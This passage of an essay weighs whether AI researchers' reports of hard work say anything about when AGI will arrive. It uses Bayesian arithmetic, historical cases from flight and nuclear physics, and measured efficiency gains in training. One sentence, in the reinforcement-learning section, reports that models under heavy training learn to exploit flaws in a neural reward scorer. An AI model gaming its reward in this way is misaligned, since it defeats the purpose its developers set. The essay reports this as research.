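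He has sounded much the same since. In his review of 2025, published that December, he named training on automatically scored tasks as the major new stage in building language models. He ended by saying he expected both rapid progress and a great deal of remaining work, and he gave no new date. In 2026 he released a setup in which an AI agent tunes the training of a small language model by itself. This relieves some of the toil he had complained of at OpenAI, but the agent may still retain nothing from the work once it finishes.

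## Whether the work would feel this hard if AGI were near

A practitioner can be right that the work is hard and still give a listener almost no information about when AGI will arrive. The practitioner's account is evidence about timing only when it would be different if AGI were close.

### Why frontier work always feels hard

Engineers at the frontier would find their work hard however close AGI was, because they are given the work that is hard. Yudkowsky described this selection effect when he remarked that nobody pays engineers to do what is easy. Leading laboratories put their staff on things that are only just possible, then move them on when those things become routine. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky concluded that engineers can't rely on their work feeling easier to warn them that AGI is near.

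Suppose a laboratory's tools improve so quickly that any given task takes half as long each year, and the laboratory always picks projects that will take its team twelve months. The team has a gruelling year in 2020 and another in 2026, though the 2026 project would have taken 64 years with the 2020 tools. The engineers would describe both years as about equally hard, and they would say the same of the last project before AGI if it also took twelve months.

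Companies also stop funding projects that get nowhere, so the hopeless ones disappear along with the easy ones. The remaining tasks are hard but feasible, a fairly narrow range that shifts as the tools improve.

Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, adds that research tools will "always feel janky", and he thinks nobody should use that to argue anything about timelines. Research means doing something new, which turns up new problems, and it is very unlikely that anyone has already made a good tool for a problem that didn't exist three months ago. In computer vision, one of his examples, researchers once designed by hand the features that a program would look for in an image. Neural networks that learn their own features made this skill obsolete, but researchers then began tinkering with the design of the networks instead. Irpan, who worked on robots, saw those same networks simply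 as a tool that had got much better.

The selection effect explains only why new work feels hard. If the frontier tasks of five years ago were still as hard for everyone who tried them, that difficulty would be evidence of slow progress, because selection could not explain it.

### What a report of hardship is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Call "near" the case where AGI arrives within ten years and "far" every other case. After experts report that the work is hard, the probability of "near" is

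P(near | report) = P(report | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(report | near) × P(near) + P(report | far) × P(far)]

Someone might start with a 20% probability that AGI is near, and think experts would report hardship with probability 0.95 if it were near and 0.99 if it were far. Hearing experts report hardship should then lower their estimate to (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.982 ≈ 19.3%, a drop of less than one percentage point.

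If the first figure is 0.5 instead, the estimate falls to about 11% (0.10 ÷ 0.892). The whole disagreement is therefore about how often experts would complain if AGI were near.

The selection effect justifies a probability of 0.95 that the work would feel hard if AGI were within ten years. The remaining 0.05 allows for a world in which the remaining steps are routine, or in which AI already does so much of the work that the staff find it easy. A probability of 0.5 seems too low, because even if AGI is nine years away, the first eight years could be hard. Someone might still choose 0.5 if they expected AGI to come from a known recipe that only needed more money.

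A lower figure is more plausible for a shorter period. If somebody gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving within one year, a figure of 0.5 would cut that to about 1.5%. That is a real change in the estimate, though a drop of only about 1.5 percentage points.

Even 0.5 is not low enough to support the conclusion that AGI is decades away. For reports of hardship to lower the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 1%, experts close to AGI would have to report hardship only 4% of the time. It is hard to think of any ambitious engineering project whose staff reported hardship that rarely.

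The complaints are not independent evidence, because the same selection effect produces all of them. If they were independent, and each multiplied the odds that AGI is near by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, a hundred of them would lower the probability from 20% to 0.4%. But once a listener knows that frontier work feels hard to the people who do it, hearing the same from a hundredth engineer adds almost nothing.

If experts said that the work had become easy, that would be much stronger evidence than their usual report that it is hard. With the original figures, it would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 56% (0.01 ÷ 0.018). The usual report is such weak evidence because the chance of hearing the opposite is under 2%. Yudkowsky doubted that experts would call the work easy before AGI arrived. He expected that just before AGI, they would still be explaining how much pain and tweaking their systems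 need, even though any graduate student could easily do nearly everything that had been possible in 2017.

More specific reports can be more informative than "it is hard". The table compares four reports, each with a starting probability of 20%. The figures for the last two are only illustrations.

| What practitioners report | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is far | 20% becomes |
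|---|---|---|---|
| The work is hard (strong selection effect) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 19% |
| The work is hard (weak selection effect) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 11% |
| A task that took a team a year now takes one person a week | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Nobody knows where to begin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10% |

A fall in difficulty is informative because, unlike a complaint about this year's work, it measures how fast the field is progressing. The kind of difficulty matters too. Experts would complain about crashed training runs whether AGI was near or far, but they would be less likely to say that nobody knows where to begin if it were near.

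### Flight

Past breakthroughs offer a rough test of the 0.95 figure, because they show whether people who were close to success found the work hard. The standard example is Wilbur Wright. In the summer of 1901, when he was 34, he and his brother Orville tested their second glider in North Carolina. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had surveyed all of aviation, visited their camp and told them that their results were better than anyone's before. But the brothers considered the experiments a failure, given the time and money they had spent and how far they still had to go. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's account, in which he predicted that men would fly some day but "that it would not be within our lifetime". The brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903.

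Accounts of the remark differ. Wilbur gave the figure as fifty years in a 1908 speech in Paris, and Orville later remembered it as a thousand. Wilbur's own two versions, "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime", roughly agree, since he was 34 at the time, but both are recollections. Michael Aird points out in *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) that Wilbur may have improved the story afterwards, or may have been venting his frustration without meaning the remark as a forecast. Frustration seems likely, since he was on his way home from a disappointing trip. The remark is therefore better evidence of how the work felt two years before success than of a failed forecast.

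According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the Wright brothers had designed their wings from published tables, but their gliders produced much less lift than the tables predicted. The first one, in 1900, should have carried a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles an hour, but it needed more than 25, with the wings tilted far more steeply. Back in Ohio, the brothers fixed test surfaces to a bicycle and rode it up and down the street, and then built a wind tunnel in their shop. They concluded that a standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had trusted for nearly 150 years, should have been 0.0033 instead of 0.005. Lift is proportional to that figure, so a wing designed with the old one would give only two-thirds of the expected lift. By the end of December they had tested 38 wing shapes and had reliable data of their own.

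So within about four months of Wilbur's prediction, the brothers had found and corrected a major cause of the failure that prompted it. They could not have inferred from how hard the summer had been that the cause was a wrong number in a table. Chanute compared the glider with everyone else's, which was a better indicator than the brothers' comparison with what their calculations had led them to expect.

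### The atom

Rutherford's "moonshine" is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Nature's report of his talk, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), mentions the warning in a single sentence at the end of a long review of experiments. The Times printed more of his reasoning, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. A proton releases energy when it hits an atom, but nearly all the protons miss, so he was right to call proton bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

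Rutherford doesn't complain in either account that splitting atoms is laborious. That part is Yudkowsky's guess about how a nuclear physicist of 1933 might have felt. Rutherford took a true statement about one method and extended it to every method, which is the same mistake as assuming that today's tools for building AI are the only ones there will ever be. A better tool, the neutron, had been discovered the year before. According to Nature, the talk also covered the neutron, and future experiments were certain to show that it was "a very powerful weapon of research". Neutrons later made the chain reaction possible.

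The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy, feared the weapon that could follow, and deliberately played the prospect down. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's remark is evidence of what experts say in public but not of what they believe. Aird, following the philosopher Toby Ord, also notes that the remark annoyed Leo Szilard and set him looking for a way to prove it wrong, which makes the coincidence of dates less remarkable. A commenter replied that this makes the case *more* alarming, since an expert's dismissal helped bring about the thing he dismissed.

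Szilard is a better test, although he isn't on Yudkowsky's list. He probably believed in the chain reaction more than anyone alive. He had thought of it in 1933 and spent years looking for an element that could sustain one. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that his last candidate, indium, failed in 1938. On December 21 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application, because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper that revealed the fission of uranium, the discovery that made a chain reaction possible. Szilard heard about it in January, saw at once what it meant, and cancelled his letter.

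#### What Fermi said

According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the first reactor. The story comes from Szilard, whose account differs slightly. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might emit neutrons when it split, which could lead to a chain reaction and then to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the two men went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said "ten per cent". Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

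"90% confidence that it was impossible" matches Fermi's estimate of a 10% chance that it was possible, but it sounds like a conclusion reached after study. Fermi gave his figure before anyone at Columbia University, where he worked, had looked for the neutrons. He had thought of the possibility independently and set up his own experiment to check it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, gives the figure as 10 percent.

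On March 3, 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn performed the experiment. Once they had the radium and the beryllium, they saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's 10% had been an estimate about an unknown fact of nature and had little to do with difficulty. He did not say that a reactor would take fifty years of hard work. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said something like that a year later, but admits that he didn't keep the citation, so the claim should not be used as evidence here.

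Aird adds that a 10% forecast is not a mistake just because the event happens, since one in ten good 10% forecasts should come true. A commenter objected that most listeners hear "remote possibility" rather than "ten per cent", and that an expert who thinks 10% and says "remote" misleads them as badly as one who is wrong. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to ask AI practitioners for numbers.

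### Go

The game of Go provides an example from AI itself. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of its day. By Irpan's account, Coulom said that superhuman Go was about ten years away, but the first signs that it could happen came one year later, and AlphaGo achieved it a year after that.

Coulom had helped to invent the tree search that strong Go programs used, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. These networks came largely from work on image recognition. Ten years may have been a sensible estimate for improving tree search alone, but it could not account for a method from a neighbouring field.

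Of the four cases people usually cite, only Wright's is clearly about how hard the work felt. Szilard's, which is not among the four, is another. The cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Coulom make a different point, that experts can be wrong about what is coming.

### When hardship did mean delay

Other fields have been hard for decades because success was decades away. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years. Physicists then found that the hot gas escaped from every magnetic trap they built, and when they fixed one kind of leak, they often found another. In December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target after delivering 2.05 megajoules to it with lasers, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules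 from the grid. No fusion power station supplies electricity today. Someone who listened to weary fusion physicists in 1970 and concluded that fusion power was far off would have been right.

Machine vision began with even greater optimism. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned for summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. The system was supposed to name objects by the end of August by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. Researchers took more than four decades to build programs that could do this reliably for ordinary photographs.

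The team's difficulty was strong evidence that vision was hard, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an observer in June 1966 had given the summer plan an 80% chance of being about right. The chance that the team would still be struggling in the autumn was perhaps 5% if vision was a summer's work and 95% if it wasn't. Seeing the team still struggling would then have cut the observer's confidence in the plan from 80% to 17%. If vision were easy, the students should have finished soon, so their failure counted heavily against that belief. But hardly anyone who expects AGI soon thinks it is easy to build. They expect companies to spend enormous sums and employ thousands of skilled people to get there, so they aren't surprised that those people are working hard.

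Driverless cars fall in between. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within about five years. But the cars kept meeting situations their developers had not prepared them for. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open rides without a human driver to the general public until October 2020, and only around Phoenix. Its driverless taxis have since spread to San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities, and by Waymo's own analyses they are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. As of late 2026, though, most cities have no driverless taxis.

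So the difficulty delayed driverless taxis by several years in the first city and by longer elsewhere. But a sceptic who had concluded in 2015 that they were fifty years away would have been wrong by many more years than Brin was.

In hindsight, flight differed from fusion because the Wrights' trouble with lift came largely from one error that they could find and correct, whereas fusion researchers kept solving one problem and uncovering another. This difference was not obvious in August 1901, when flight looked rather like fusion. Besides its poor lift, the 1901 glider had developed a new fault, in which it began a turn and then swung back the other way, and the brothers went home with more questions than they had brought.

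### Why the anecdotes can't give a rate

Even a large number of stories like these can't show how often experts who find their work hard are close to success, because people choose the stories, including Rutherford's, for their endings. Wilbur Wright's remark is famous because he flew two years later. Similarly, fusion, vision and driverless cars are examples here because progress on them turned out to be slow.

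Aird explains the problem in Bayesian terms. People who went looking for experts' mistakes found four good examples. They would very probably have found four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the discovery hardly favours either hypothesis. Four failures in a *random* sample of four forecasts would be stronger evidence that experts are often wrong. He also notes that Yudkowsky, Ord and Stuart Russell drew on the same small set of cases. They may have borrowed from one another, or clear examples may be hard to find.

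Perfectly calibrated experts would produce such stories too. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the winning roll, so the person rolling is right to say "about 20 more" even then. Inventions may sometimes be like this. If a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment, with an average wait of fifty years, the chance that it comes within the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/50), or about 4%. Out of a thousand correct forecasts of "fifty years on average", around 39 would look badly wrong within two years.

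Another reader objected that AI is unlike a die because people can study it and learn more. That is true, and good evidence should shorten or lengthen the expected wait. But the die example still shows that someone who predicted a fifty-year wait two years before the event did not necessarily use bad judgement.

A better method is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) took its forecasts from a single well-known 1960s book, so that the book's successes and failures would both count. To test the argument from difficulty in the same way, we would list fields in which practitioners said the work was painfully hard, choosing them without regard to the outcome, and record how many years each then took. Without such a list, the cases of Wright and Szilard show only that hardship is quite possible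 close to success. They rule out a very low probability of complaints when AGI is near, but they are not enough to choose between 0.5 and 0.95. The case for the higher figure depends mainly on the selection effect.

### Whose view of the difficulty counts

Yudkowsky also discounts most reports because the date of a breakthrough depends on the people with the most knowledge and the best ideas, and most practitioners have only average knowledge. People outside the leading project can't tell from their own work that success is close, because they don't know what its members know. Three months before the first reactor ran in December 1942, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because he could see how to produce it. A physicist who knew nothing of the project might still have thought nuclear energy was decades away while the reactor was running.

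"Nobody knows where to begin" is one of the more informative reports in the table, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from an outsider. A person at the centre of the leading project would probably know if somebody did know where to begin. An outsider can only say "I don't know where to begin", and would say it almost as often if AGI were near. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that AGI is near. If an insider would make the report with probability 0.3 when AGI is near and 0.7 when it is far, hearing it lowers the 20% to 10%. For an outsider, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.7, it lowers the 20% only to 19%.

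The best-informed people also have the hardest tasks, so their knowledge does not strengthen the argument that AGI is far off because the work feels hard. It would be more useful to ask them what remains to be done than how they feel about the work.

If no outsider's observation can ever count against a secret breakthrough, then anyone can believe in one at any time. A commenter named Sarah, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, made this objection under his essay. She wrote that a hidden lead is always possible, but "absence of evidence is (weak) evidence of absence". When she read new papers from the top conferences, she was surprised by how little the field could do about as often as by how much. She would not have expected that even split if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless the secretive researchers were unusually good at hiding their lead.

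Her reply is sound, and "weak" is the right word. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that some laboratory is secretly close to AGI. If there were such a laboratory, the outsider would have a 70% chance of noticing nothing unusual, compared with 95% if there were not. Noticing nothing would then lower the outsider's estimate from 10% to 7.6%.

Noticing nothing is weaker evidence that AGI is far off when the laboratories publish less. Aird argued in 2020 that the atomic bomb was a poor guide to AI, because governments built it in wartime secrecy while the leading AI laboratories were, if anything, worryingly open. The laboratories have since become less open, and OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. If secrecy raises the chance of noticing nothing if AGI is near from 0.7 to 0.9, the outsider's 10% probability that it is near falls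 only to 9.5%.

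## How quickly hard things become easy

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay considers how quickly hard work in AI becomes easy. He asked on Twitter for the number N such that one computer-science graduate can now do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks N years ago. The most common answer was five. That sounded right to him, though he added that reality is never so neat.

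In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student in Toronto, trained it in under a week on two gaming GPUs. A student could already afford that hardware, but the software was hard because he had to write his own GPU code. By 2017, when the essay appeared, a student could load AlexNet from a free library with one line of code and train it with a ready-made script.

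The answer to Yudkowsky's question depends on what counts as doing it. A student can download a finished model and use it on the day of its release, but that doesn't show how hard the model would be to train. Training one from scratch is a better test, although copying is still easier than inventing. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version. By August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, had trained their own with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Two people could do the work within six months, but an ordinary student would have lacked the money.

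The rule that hard things quickly become easy fits less well in the physical world. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in 2020, and six years later a student still couldn't build such a service, even given ten years.

If a frontier result takes ten people a year, it takes 520 person-weeks. For N to be five, one person must be able to reproduce it in a week five years later, so the labour required must fall by a factor of 520, or a factor of about 3.5 each year. Nobody has measured labour in this way, but several groups have measured compute.

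### Compute for a fixed result

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked it for image recognition. They measured how much training compute network designs from successive years needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, because each pass through the photographs took half as many operations and the network needed 22 times fewer passes. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have contributed a factor of 11 over the same period.

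The factor of 44 is rough, because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The rate also varies between tasks. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 61 in three years, or nearly fourfold a year. At these rates, the compute needed would fall over five years by a factor of about 14 for image recognition and about 950 for translation.

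The cost of training a network can fall faster than the compute it requires. Hernandez and Brown also describe an open contest in which the price of training a network to a somewhat higher accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms, cheaper chip rental and better use of the chips all contributed.

For recent general-purpose models, the best-known estimate is about sixfold a year. It comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to deal with the short life of tests. Early models all score near zero on a hard test and late models all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test covers many years. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the formula

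score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The values are the ones that best fit 1,324 published scores.

The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

In this equation, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, since only the compute differs within such a family. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. After a year's rise, a developer can reach the same capability with ln F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, which means about one-sixth of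 the compute, because e^1.77 is about 6.

This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from three families of four models each. A low k means extra compute helps little, so better methods must account for most of the progress. The first two families give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third family but had no firm reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1 (no improvement in methods) to 50.

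### Training GPT-2 again

GPT-2 is a case that anyone can check. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a free set of programs for training small language models, and its contributors compete to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on 22 tests in the shortest time. Each uses a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour.

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, estimates that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He reconstructed this figure from an online discussion and a published description of the model, since OpenAI did not publish the cost. His own run on January 29, 2026 took 3.04 hours and cost $73, 589 times less. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he rounded this to a 600-fold drop in cost, or about 2.5-fold a year.

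By March 9 the time was down to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. A run of that length costs about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost. An automatically generated summary from June, RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), lists the latest record as 1.65 hours, set on March 14.

GPT-2 therefore passes the graduate-student test easily after seven years. It had arguably passed by July 2024, a little over five years after OpenAI announced it, when Karpathy reproduced the model on the same type of machine in 24 hours for $672. Karpathy is an expert rather than a graduate student, but someone else might have managed it sooner.

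#### Chips and methods

Cheaper chips account for a small part of the fall in cost. In 2019, a board of four Google chips rented for $8 an hour and could do at most 420 trillion operations a second, or about 52 trillion per dollar of hourly rent. An H100 rents for $3 an hour and can do about 989 trillion, or 330 trillion per dollar, which is 6.3 times as many. Dividing the 589-fold fall in cost by 6.3 leaves a factor of about 94 for everything else.

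Part of that 94-fold reduction came from keeping the chips busier, and the rest from needing fewer operations. Karpathy's January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about half of what his GPUs could have done in the time. The share OpenAI used in the original run is unknown. If it was 25%, that run used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, 47 times as many as Karpathy's, and busier chips account for the remaining factor of two. If it was 15%, the number of operations fell 28-fold, and if it was 40%, 75-fold.

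A 47-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.7 times a year. This matches the AlexNet figure but is far below sixfold a year, which would have cut the compute about 250,000-fold. Better methods may help large models more than small ones, and nanochat's models are tiny by present standards. Ho and colleagues mention this possibility but lacked the data to test it. Their formula also counts only training compute. Many recent models use much more compute per answer than older ones did, and the formula counts the resulting gains as the effect of better methods. The GPT-2 case is a reason to treat sixfold a year as a high estimate for small language models, and perhaps for large ones too.

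The $43 covers only the last run, not the failed experiments or the work of preparing the training text. The January run used FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face had filtered for educational value using ratings from Llama 3, a model that cost far more to train than GPT-2. The 22 tests include school science questions, so part of the gain may come from educational text being a better match for the tests.

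### Small gains multiply

All the leaderboard runs of early 2026 used the same type of machine, so better chips can't explain the improvement between them.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 | Starting point | |
| February 2 | 2.91 | Less precise numbers in most calculations | 1.04 |
| February 5 | 2.76 | Twice as much text in each training step | 1.05 |
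| March 3 | 2.02 | Different training text | 1.37 |
| March 9 | 1.80 | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.12 |

Together these changes made training 1.69 times as fast in less than six weeks. None of them looks like a breakthrough. The largest was the new training text, a collection from Nvidia that another contributor found after Karpathy had tried several others, each of which made the results worse.

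Luck still affected the results. nanochat reports seven identical runs for the March 3 entry, and three of them scored below GPT-2. The entry counted because the average score was just above GPT-2's.

Irpan used arithmetic to explain why such small gains matter. To get results ten times better, researchers can find one tenfold improvement or ten improvements of 1.26 times each, because the gains multiply and 1.26¹⁰ is about 10. If the gains only added, results would be 3.6 times better. He thought finding ten small improvements could be much easier, especially for ten experts with different skills. He wrote this in 2020, just after concluding that his own timeline estimate had not allowed enough for better tools.

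This helps explain how slow work can produce fast progress. An engineer who spends three hard months making one part of the system 26% better may well feel that the field is moving slowly. But if nine colleagues do the same for other parts, the whole system becomes ten times better in those three months.

Efficiency gains multiply fully only when they remove different kinds of waste. Hernandez and Brown report that one technique, batch normalisation, cut the compute needed to reach a certain level of accuracy 14-fold, and that a new network design cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy 4.3-fold. Multiplying these gives a 60-fold gain, more than the 44-fold gain from all the advances up to 2019 together. The two measurements used different targets, but they show why the product of figures from separate papers may not match the total gain.

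The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train an even smaller model to a fixed level of error, also on eight H100s, covers a longer period. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes a year later, and to 77 seconds in June 2026, according to a post in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). Changes to the network's design, the training method and the GPU code thus made training 35 times faster in two years, or nearly six times faster each year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, considers such contests useful evidence because the task resembles real AI research and many people contribute to it. But contestants tune everything to one small model and one target, and the first entry had not been built for speed, so the rate of improvement is probably higher than for research in general.

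### Image generators that kept collapsing

Training can also become more reliable, which its price doesn't fully reflect. In 2017, Yudkowsky's example of a practitioner's misery was someone up at 2 a.m. trying to stabilise a generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading method for producing realistic images.

A GAN consists of two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator trains to fool the discriminator, so every improvement in one network changes the other's task.

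A simple contest of this kind shows what can go wrong. One player controls x and wants x × y to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. They balance at x = y = 0. Suppose both players adjust their numbers at the same time, each by 0.1 (the learning rate) times the slope. The new x is x − 0.1y and the new y is y + 0.1x, so x² + y² grows by 1% at every step. The players spiral away from the balance point, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started, even though each player always moved its number in the direction that helped it, given the other's current number.

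Real GANs are more complicated, and researchers found many ways to stabilize them, but these had drawbacks. BigGAN, the best image generator of its day, could be kept from collapsing during training in 2018 by restraining the discriminator, but this made the images much worse. Letting the training collapse and using a copy of the network saved shortly before gave better results.

Diffusion models replaced this contest with an ordinary prediction task. The computer adds random noise to a photograph, and the network estimates the noise. Because the computer generated the noise, the right answer is available, and the error is simply the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. To produce a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training is steadier than with a GAN because the right answer doesn't depend on a second network that is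 also changing. A falling error also generally means that the model is improving, which is not true of a GAN.

In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI showed that diffusion models could produce better images than BigGAN. Within about four years of Yudkowsky's essay, his example of late-night toil, training GANs, was becoming outdated.

Some of the difficulty moved to generating the images. A GAN produces an image in one pass through the network, whereas early diffusion models needed about a thousand. In 2020, generating 50,000 tiny images on the same GPU took around 20 hours with a diffusion model and less than a minute with a GAN. Researchers have since cut the number of passes to a handful, in some cases by training with a discriminator, as GANs do.

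### Reinforcement learning with a head start

RL was so unreliable in 2018 that correct code could fail on a simulated pendulum because of an unlucky random seed. Much of the trouble came from starting with systems that had no prior training. RL can strengthen only what a system already does at least occasionally. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time and a reward only at the end. A system that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will practically never receive a reward to learn from.

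Now suppose the system has already learned enough from text to make the right choice 91% of the time. It then completes the whole task in about 15% of attempts. If it tries 16 times, the chance of at least one success is 93%, and training can make what it did in a successful attempt more likely.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained R1-Zero. It took a language model that had learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning, with automatic scoring and no worked examples of reasoning. The model's single-attempt success rate on difficult problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

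The head start was possible because an older difficulty, the need for labelled data, had eased. Irpan had expected this need to hold the field back. Writing ten times as many labels may well take ten times as many people, whereas training a model ten times larger does not. Etzioni still had this problem in mind in 2018. A language model mostly avoids it because the next word of the text serves as the label, and, as Irpan noted, nobody had to check every sentence before GPT-3 trained on it.

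RL on language models has also become more predictable. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to do it. With the best recipe, they could fit a curve to the early part of a run and predict fairly well how the model would perform after up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

Choosing the reward is still hard. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers, because it had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a network's flaws. This limited R1-Zero's training to tasks whose answers a program can check.

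RL also improves a weak starting model less. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a much smaller model, that model reached only 47% on the mathematics problems. It reached 72.6% when it learned from the large model's written solutions instead. Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches models anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL-trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Other researchers have reported new abilities after longer training.

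Robots have benefited less, since nobody has a record of physical movement comparable to the text on the internet. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using simulations with many random variations. Irpan got the impression from the paper that OpenAI had spent a year working out which variations to include. A language model that writes simulation code can shorten that search, as Irpan predicted in 2020, but someone still has to notice what the simulation lacks.

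### Large runs that kept failing

In 2022 Meta published the logbook of a team that had trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Several times the model's error also shot up and stayed high, so the engineers returned to an earlier copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and resumed training.

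Google had similar trouble that year with PaLM, which was three times as large. The error jumped about 20 times, at irregular intervals. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the model from before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. This worked, though the engineers couldn't fully explain why. The same batches caused no jump when the team fed them to a different copy of the model, so bad text wasn't the cause.

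Later developers reported much smoother runs. In December 2024 DeepSeek wrote that its V3 model had trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces without any irrecoverable jump in the error and without going back to an earlier copy of the model. The run may still have had jumps that settled by themselves. In July 2025 Moonshot AI reported no jumps at all for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and trained on 15.5 trillion word-pieces.

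In a smaller trial, Moonshot had found a specific cause of instability. A transformer computes scores that determine how much each word affects the others. Under Moonshot's new training method, some of these scores grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable. The company fixed this by shrinking the responsible weights whenever a score went above 100. Both companies had good reason to publicise their successes, and a developer whose run fails may never write about it. In 2025, Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after training it on a trillion word-pieces. Still, runs far larger than Meta's can now finish without the constant intervention that OPT needed.

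Hardware fails as often as ever, but the failures take up much less of engineers' time. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

#### Choosing settings for a model too big to tune

Settings tuned on a small model often don't carry over to a large one. In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of units in each layer.

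The same learning rate has a larger effect in a wider network because each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before. Suppose each signal has size 1, and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. With 256 incoming signals, the total moves by 0.256. With 4,096, it moves by about 4.1, which may be far too much. Dividing the wider network's learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.256.

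In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out such rules for every part of a network, so that the best settings barely change as the network gets wider. They called the method μTransfer. They tuned a model with 40 million weights, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than the published version of GPT-3 at that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

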